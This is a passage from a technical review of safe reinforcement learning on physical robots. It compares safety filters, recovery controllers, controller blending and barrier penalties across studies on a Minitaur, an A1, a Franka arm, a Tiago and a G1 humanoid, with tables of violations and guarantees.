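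Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, changed the training target so that zero separates safe from unsafe. Their safety learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each step outside the failure set, and more the further away it is. Entering the failure set at step $t$ costs

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this penalty is 100 at the start of an episode and about 15,000 after 500 steps. The growth cancels the discounting, so the discounted penalty for an unavoidable failure is at least 100 however far ahead the failure lies. The rewards collected before the failure add up to less than that. The best achievable value is therefore negative exactly when failure is unavoidable. With a fixed penalty of 100, as in Dyna-SAuR, the value can be positive if the failure is more than about 69 steps away.

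The filter executes the proposed action if its value is above a threshold, and otherwise picks the action with the highest value. Sue and colleagues proved that a threshold of 0 keeps the machine safe if the learned values are exactly right. Trained networks never learn exactly right values, so the researchers raise the threshold until the filter works in tests, and the evidence for safety is again empirical.

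Soft actor-critic trained the filter in a simulation of a car that moves at a fixed speed and has to steer around a forbidden circle. Over ten runs, an unfiltered policy completed 1.7% of test episodes without a violation, and the filtered policy completed 100%. With the filter, the return fell from 46.4 to 7.1, though two other fully safe methods scored lower. The same filter kept random actions and policies from two other algorithms safe, but 1.2% of episodes had a violation when it was used with a policy from PPO.

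These figures are for finished filters, and Sue and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred during training. Their task learner and safety learner share experience, and the task learner continues its episode after entering the failure set, so the car must have been free to enter it.

The method was also tested on a soft silicone limb, which bends when an electric current heats metal coils inside it. A simulator trained on recordings of the limb moving at random made predictions that were off by about 15 degrees. The filter kept the limb within its 30-degree limit during a fixed sequence of movements that would otherwise have exceeded it, but only with a threshold of 90, which made the filter very conservative.

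### Why some knowledge has to come first

All of these methods start with some prior knowledge, and without it none could avoid every failure. Suppose the cart is 1 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s with its full brakes restored, and the learner has only two commands, −2 and +2. The motor's wires may have been swapped, in which case −2 accelerates the cart and +2 brakes it. Only full braking avoids a crash, but the learner doesn't know which command brakes. One wrong command leaves the cart 0.79 m from the wall at 2.2 m/s, where it needs 1.21 m to stop.

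Before its first action, the learner has the same information under both wirings, so it chooses −2 with the same probability $p$ under both. It crashes with probability $1-p$ under normal wiring and $p$ under swapped wiring. These probabilities add up to 1, so whatever its algorithm or network size, the learner has at least a one-half chance of crashing under at least one of the wirings.

The odds of survival get worse if the machine faces several such choices and knowing the answer to one does not help with the next. With $n$ choices there are $2^n$ possible worlds, and any learner's probability of survival, averaged over these worlds, is $2^{-n}$. In at least one world its probability of survival is therefore at most $2^{-n}$, which is about one in a thousand for ten choices.

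Eisele and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge "ill-defined", and As and colleagues call the problem of safe exploration without assumptions "ill-posed". Neither paper proves an impossibility theorem. The wiring argument proves the simplest case, but it only rules out a guarantee of zero failures. A learner that survives its first crash, or can replace the cart, has learned the wiring and needn't crash again, so learning with few failures remains possible.

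A little prior knowledge can be enough to keep a learner safe. Suppose the cart starts at 2 m/s, at least 1.42 m from the wall, and the learner is given the strength of the brakes and the fact that only the two wirings are possible. It can then try either command for one step to find out which one brakes, because there will still be room to stop even if that command accelerates the cart. ActSafe's starting policies play the same role as this distance, and its kernel assumption lets it apply what it learns in one state to others.

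The knowledge a filter needs can come from a model of the machine, a simulator, a controller that is already safe, or records of past failures. A model or a safe controller can in principle prevent every failure, if engineers can confirm that it is reliable without testing the machine until it breaks. Simulators and past records mostly change where the failures happen. A safety critic trained in simulation learns from simulated crashes, and it protects the real machine only as far as the simulator matches that machine. Records of past failures come from real machines that have already crashed.

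Moving failures into the initial data collection can be worthwhile when they do little harm. Random movements did a silicone limb little harm, and a simulated walker can fall any number of times. On a real walking robot, 4 million steps of partly random movement would probably cause more falls than the filter could later prevent. A fair comparison of learned filters would therefore also count the failures in the initial data.

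## Training on physical robots, and running without the filter afterwards

Only a physical robot can test whether the safety mechanism's model is close enough to the real machine (premise 3). The test is hardest when the policy learns on the robot with the mechanism active, because the mechanism then has to handle an untrained policy's random actions as well as real floors, motors and sensors. If the policy learns behind a filter in simulation and then moves to the robot, most of its random phase is over before it controls a real motor. If engineers add a filter to a finished policy, the filter only has to correct a policy that already works. So only learning on the robot directly tests the claim that a filter makes training safe.

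### A limit on average tilt

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, returned to the Minitaur, the small four-legged robot from the 2018 experiments. They used SAC-Lagrangian, the version of soft actor-critic with a second multiplier, to limit the tilt of the body. Their safety signal, in degrees, is

$$f = \min(15 - |\text{pitch}|,\ 30 - |\text{roll}|),$$

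which is positive while the robot is within both limits. The constraint requires the average of $f$ to be at least zero.

The constraint applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out falls. A level robot scores 15 and a robot lying on its side (a roll of 90 degrees) scores −60, so four level steps offset one step on its side.

Ha and colleagues also wanted the robot to train without a person nearby. The robot learned two policies at once, one for walking forwards and one for walking backwards, and before every episode a simple program picked the direction that led back to the middle of the training area. A hand-written controller stood the robot up after a fall. A low-pass filter smoothed the motor commands to reduce wear, and the cables hung from a rod above the robot to reduce tangling.

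On flat ground, both policies learned to walk in 1.5 hours, with about 60,000 steps each, compared with 160,000 steps for one policy in 2018. Two of the three training runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two because the robot got stuck in a corner. The 2018 method had needed hundreds of interventions in a run. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats with crevices. On these surfaces the robot needed 20 to 30 manual resets, mostly because the training area was smaller.

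These figures count only manual resets, so they miss most falls, because the stand-up controller got the robot back on its feet. Only a simulation isolates the effect of the tilt limit. In that simulation, Ha and colleagues counted about 40 falls during training with the limit and over 100 without it. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to fewer falls than the limit, but finding that weight takes repeated training runs, and the robot falls during those too.

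### A recovery policy that takes over

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a mechanism closer to a safety filter. The robot was a Unitree A1, the same type that later learned to walk in 20 minutes. A recovery controller takes over when the robot enters a *trigger set* of states that are close to a fall but still recoverable. For the A1, these were states with the body below 0.2 m or above 0.3 m, tilted by more than 15 degrees, moving sideways faster than 0.5 m/s or rolling faster than 0.5 rad/s.

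A mechanism of this kind has to trigger earlier than the cart's filter, because it checks only the robot's current state and not where the next action would lead. At 2 m/s, one step of full acceleration uses up 0.42 m of the cart's stopping margin, so a controller that checked only the current state would have to brake whenever less than 0.42 m was left. The robot's policy acted 125 times a second, so each step used up much less margin.

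The recovery controller is designed to return control once a model predicts that the learner will stay out of the trigger set for a chosen number of steps. In a simulated task with narrow foot placement, which the paper calls catwalk, predicting 20 steps ahead cut falls from 551 to 204 in 13,600 attempts but nearly doubled the time spent in recovery. The real robot's computer was too slow for this prediction, so each recovery lasted a fixed one second. The hardware results therefore test the trigger set and the recovery controller, but not the model-based prediction.

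The table gives the results on the real A1. The right-hand column shows the share of steps under recovery at the start and end of training.

| Task | Training | Falls | Steps under recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 min | 0 | 20% to almost 0% |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% at the start |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 min | fewer than 5 | 82.5% to 67.5% |

The robot ended up using 34% less energy than with its standard trot, and it placed its feet 41% closer together on the catwalk. An earlier method, Recovery RL, also had no falls at the start of the catwalk task, but its recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of the steps, which left the learner little to learn from. (The paper's abstract gives 115 minutes of hardware time, whereas the three tasks add up to 102. The figure for the first task leaves out position resets and battery changes, which may explain the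 difference.)

Seventy-four minutes without a fall is a good result, but it doesn't establish a low fall rate. If falls are independent and equally likely at any time, a robot that falls once every 25 minutes on average has about a 5% chance of going 74 minutes without one.

Several other things made the task easier than unaided exploration with soft actor-critic. The learner was a policy-gradient method that chose only step frequency, timing and foot placement, while a conventional controller computed the motor torques, so even random choices produced coordinated steps. The two-legged policy had already trained in simulation. Yang and colleagues also adjusted the trigger set on the real robot under a random policy until it prevented falls, and their totals exclude any falls from that stage. Their theorem bounds the task performance lost to errors in a linear model, not the number of falls.

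### Blending the learner with a conventional controller

Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025), in *CHEQ-ing the Box*, had a seven-jointed Franka arm polish a curved, 3D-printed workpiece. A conventional controller can follow the path, but it presses unevenly where the surface curves. CHEQ, their algorithm, mixes this controller's action with the one that soft actor-critic proposes:

$$a = (1-w)\,a_{\text{controller}} + w\,a_{\text{learner}}.$$

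The weight $w$ depends on how much an ensemble of critics disagrees. It is close to 0 when their estimates differ widely, so that the conventional controller mostly determines the action, and rises towards 1 when they agree. The learner's state includes the current weight, because the same proposed action has different effects at different weights.

A small weight $w$ limits the learner's influence but doesn't guarantee a safe action. If the cart is 1.05 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, it has to brake at 1.48 m/s² or more. Suppose $w$ is 0.2, the conventional controller brakes fully, and the learner proposes full acceleration. The cart then brakes at 1.2 m/s², which is too little to stop in time.

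The simulation experiments compared CHEQ with two versions of plain soft actor-critic. One version ended the episode whenever the robot violated limits on position, orientation, speed or force. It covered less than half of the workpiece in its first 300,000 steps and never learned the task well. The version without these limits learned to polish but failed in more than 6,000 episodes. CHEQ learned the task slightly better and had 56 failures. The paper calls this a reduction by three orders of magnitude, but the counts differ by a factor of about 100.

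The real arm trained for 8 hours, or 250,000 steps, with five failures. It outperformed the untuned conventional controller after 6,500 steps. In simulation, the learner's weight had jumped from step to step early in training without doing harm. On the real arm these jumps made the tool chatter, so Cramer and colleagues averaged the critics' disagreement over ten steps. They also raised the weight more cautiously than in simulation, and it was still only about 0.2 at the end. The five failures therefore occurred while the learner was making small corrections to a working controller. Cramer and colleagues state that CHEQ has no theoretical safety guarantee.

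### Actions that a simulator has made safer

*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) changed the set of actions the learner can choose from. The robot, a Tiago, has two arms on a mobile base, and its actions have 17 dimensions. In a rough simulation that took less than 20 minutes to build, a network called a decoder first learned a set of varied movements without any task. Its training rewarded movements with distinct effects, such as moving the base or touching a whiteboard, and penalized large or abrupt actions, collisions and excessive force.

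On the real robot, a variant of soft actor-critic then chose among these movements. Each lasted 50 control steps, or five seconds, so 50 minutes of training involved only about 600 choices. The task policy explored by randomly varying which movement it chose, and no longer sent fresh noise to the motors at every step.

The next table shows how many safety violations occurred during 50 minutes of real-world training on each task, and how many of ten trials afterwards succeeded. SERL is a version of soft actor-critic that learned from scratch on the robot's ordinary actions. RLPD started with data from a simulation of the task.

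| Task | SLAC | SERL | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a whiteboard | 1 / 9 | 8 / 0 | 34 / 4 |
| Wiping behind an obstacle | 4 / 8 | 22 / 0 | 37 / 2 |
| Pushing rubbish onto a tray | 0 / 9 | 6 / 0 | 26 / 3 |
| Sweeping rubbish into a bag | 0 / 7 | 9 / 0 | 33 / 0 |

SLAC had 5 violations in total, compared with 45 for SERL and 130 for RLPD. This is the most direct hardware comparison of soft actor-critic with and without a safety mechanism, although Hu and colleagues don't define exactly what counted as a violation.

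Four of SLAC's five violations happened in the task with an obstacle, a bin in front of the whiteboard. The simulated room had no bin, so the decoder could not have learned to avoid it, and the task policy had to learn to do so from penalties on the real robot. This fits the general difficulty with premise 1, which is that a mechanism protects only against the harms its designers included.

### Formal filters on hardware

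None of these four mechanisms checks each action against a proven safe set. Learning on hardware under a filter that does is rare. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (2026) reported it for a test rig with one degree of freedom. A brief search of other work from 2026 found no walking robot or multi-jointed arm that learned on hardware under a formally derived filter.

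Recent work on complex robots mostly uses filters in other ways. *FAITH* (2026) trains PPO through a learned filter and runs the result on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. It reports no safety statistics for its hardware demonstrations and states that learning errors rule out a formal guarantee. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter on top of finished policies for a robot hand in about four hours, without changing the policies. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) adds a barrier filter to finished policies for real robots, and *Shield-Loco* (2026) uses a predictive filter to correct walking policies. It also warns that filters that rely on learned value functions remain vulnerable in situations unlike their training.

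The table sorts the main studies by where the learning took place. It includes *CBF-RL*, whose humanoid ran without its filter after training.

| Robot and study | Learner | Mechanism | Where it learned | Training time | Violations on hardware | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur, Ha and colleagues | Soft actor-critic | Limit on average tilt | Robot | 1.5 h on flat ground | 0, 0 and 2 manual resets; no count of falls | None |
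| A1, Yang and colleagues | Policy gradient | Recovery controller | Robot, one task pre-trained in simulation | 102 min, three tasks | Fewer than 5 falls | None on falls |
| Franka arm, Cramer and colleagues | Soft actor-critic | Blend with a controller | Robot | 8 h | 5 | None |
| Tiago, Hu and colleagues | Soft actor-critic variant | Pre-trained movements | Movements in simulation, tasks on robot | 50 min per task | 5 over four tasks | None |
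| G1, Yang and colleagues, *CBF-RL* | PPO | Barrier filter and penalty | Simulation | – | No statistics | For a simplified model |
| G1, *FAITH* | PPO | Learned filter | Simulation | – | No statistics | None |
| Robot hand, *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* | Finished policy | Learned filter | Filter added afterwards | 4 h for the filter | – | None |

The violation counts aren't comparable across rows, because a fall, a manual reset and a breach of a force limit are different events. They do show that a real robot can learn for a few hours with only a handful of failures, but not that anyone has prevented failure altogether on a robot of this complexity. The mechanisms with the best hardware records have no safety proof.

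### Why a policy may depend on its filter

After training, engineers may want to remove the filter to save computation, or because the robot can't measure everything the filter needs. The theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't cover this case, since it applies to the policy and the filter together.

A filter that projects proposals gives the learner no reason to stop making unsafe ones, because they all have the same result as a proposal at the limit. In the earlier example of this aliasing, with a limit of 1.0 m/s², 59% of the ideal policy's proposals were above the limit, and the average of all its proposals was about 1.2 m/s². Using the policy's mean instead of sampling from it would therefore probably not make the cart safe without the filter.

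The danger is greater where the filter was fully in control. When the cart is 1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the filter turns every proposal into full braking, so the cart's policy there may be completely random. Without the filter, random proposals average out to coasting, and the cart hits the wall at about 2 m/s. From the first unfiltered step, the cart is also in states it never visited in training, where the policy and the critic can only extrapolate.

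If the filter replaces unsafe actions with full braking, the learner has some incentive to propose safe ones, because braking slows its progress towards the loading mark. It has no such incentive where braking is the best action anyway, and that is where an unfiltered policy most needs to brake.

### Penalties that prepare a policy for removal

The *CBF-RL* experiments, by Yang and colleagues at Caltech, tested removal directly. Alongside a barrier filter, they added a term to the reward during training:

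$$r_{\text{barrier}} = \min(\dot h + \kappa h,\ 0) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

The left-hand part is negative when the proposed action breaks the barrier condition, and it becomes more negative as the breach gets larger. The exponential part is a penalty that increases with how far the filter has to move the action, up to a maximum of 1. Used alone, it would bring back some of the aliasing, because it is nearly flat for large corrections. The left-hand part prevents this because its penalty keeps growing.

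Yang and colleagues compared versions of this method in a simulated navigation task, in which a point had to reach a goal among obstacles. They weighted the barrier term so heavily that a large correction could lower the reward by about 100 per step, while a step of progress added at most 20. The table shows how often each PPO policy reached the goal in 1,000 random layouts. In a separate test, random disturbances changed the point's velocity.

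| Training | Filter on afterwards | Filter off afterwards | Filter off, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% | – |
| Neither | – | 51.4% | – |

The policy trained with a filter but no penalty worked almost perfectly until the filter was removed. It then did worse than a policy trained without a filter, whose training had included collisions.

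A policy learns to run without the filter mainly because of the penalty. Without disturbances, adding the filter to the penalty raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, less than the chance error of about 1.2 points for a comparison of this size. With disturbances, it raised success by 4.1 points, so the filter may help the policy cope with them. The filter's clearer benefit was preventing violations during training.

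Even the best policy without a filter failed in 7.3% of layouts, about seven times as often as the same policy with its filter on.

The same method trained a G1 humanoid in simulation to avoid obstacles and climb stairs, and the real robot then did both without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when commanded to move straight at them. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, where a policy trained without the barrier method caught its feet and stumbled. These demonstrations were on particular courses and don't include a failure rate.

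A good reason to remove a filter after training is that the real robot may lack the information the filter needs. On the stairs, the barrier for the robot's feet uses the exact position of the next step, which is available in simulation. The real robot had no camera view of the stairs and relied on its joint and motion sensors, so it could not have run the same filter. The filter was useful in training because it used this extra information.

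*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses an advantage function to decide when to intervene. The function measures how much worse an action is than what a reference policy would do. The learner is penalised for actions that lead to an intervention, and it can use any unconstrained algorithm. The paper claims theoretical safety guarantees both during training and for the policy that runs afterwards. In its experiments, training involved few or no violations and the deployed policy reached a high return.

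A learner that avoids the filter's corrections loses more performance the more often the filter would correct the best safe policy. A perfect filter never needs to correct that policy for the cart, but a barrier filter with a gain of 1 would correct it repeatedly near the wall. A learner that avoids these corrections still approaches the wall slowly, even without the filter.

The A1 experiments also used a penalty. The learner recorded its own proposed actions and lost 1 unit of reward for every step under recovery, and in the energy task it almost stopped triggering recovery. But Yang and colleagues don't report a test with recovery disabled, and the two-legged policy could hardly have worked without it, since the recovery controller was still active for two thirds of the steps. Removing the added components makes even less sense for the polishing arm, where the conventional controller supplied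 about 80% of each action, or for SLAC, whose policy can't move the robot without the decoder.

To test whether a policy still needs its filter, engineers could first leave the filter on and count its interventions. If there are none in $n$ independent steps, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the cart's policy makes fewer than one unsafe proposal per million steps would therefore take about three million steps, or 83 hours of driving, without an intervention. The test conditions would have to match those of later use.

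### Forgetting, and human supervisors

A policy that has learned to avoid danger can lose this ability if it keeps training. Neural networks are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data overwrites what the network learned from old data. As a policy gets better at avoiding accidents, its recent data contain fewer of them, so it may forget how to avoid them.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch a learner play Atari games for four hours and block catastrophic actions. A second program then learned to imitate the person's decisions. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, this scheme prevented all of them without harming the learner's progress. A reinforcement learning baseline failed because of catastrophic forgetting.

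Soft actor-critic's replay buffer delays forgetting. A buffer of a million steps holds about 28 hours of the cart's experience, so the critic can keep training on an old penalty for that long. Continued exploration also produces new unsafe proposals, and with the filter and penalty in place, the learner is penalized for each one at no risk. If engineers remove the filter while learning continues, the learner has to crash to get the same information about the limit. A policy that runs without its filter should therefore stop learning, or have the filter restored whenever it trains.

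Human blocking also takes labour, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that their scheme would need an infeasible amount of it in more complex environments. *UniIntervene++* (2026) addresses this for real robots with a program that learns when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, but it keeps human takeover as a fallback. The paper also describes an earlier method, RLIF, which uses human corrections as the penalty by giving the learner a negative reward when each intervention starts.

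The alternative is to keep the filter permanently and train the policy to work with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same learned filter in training and operation, and describes this as critical to its method. Its policies learn to avoid unnecessary corrections, and the filter still makes the corrections they need.
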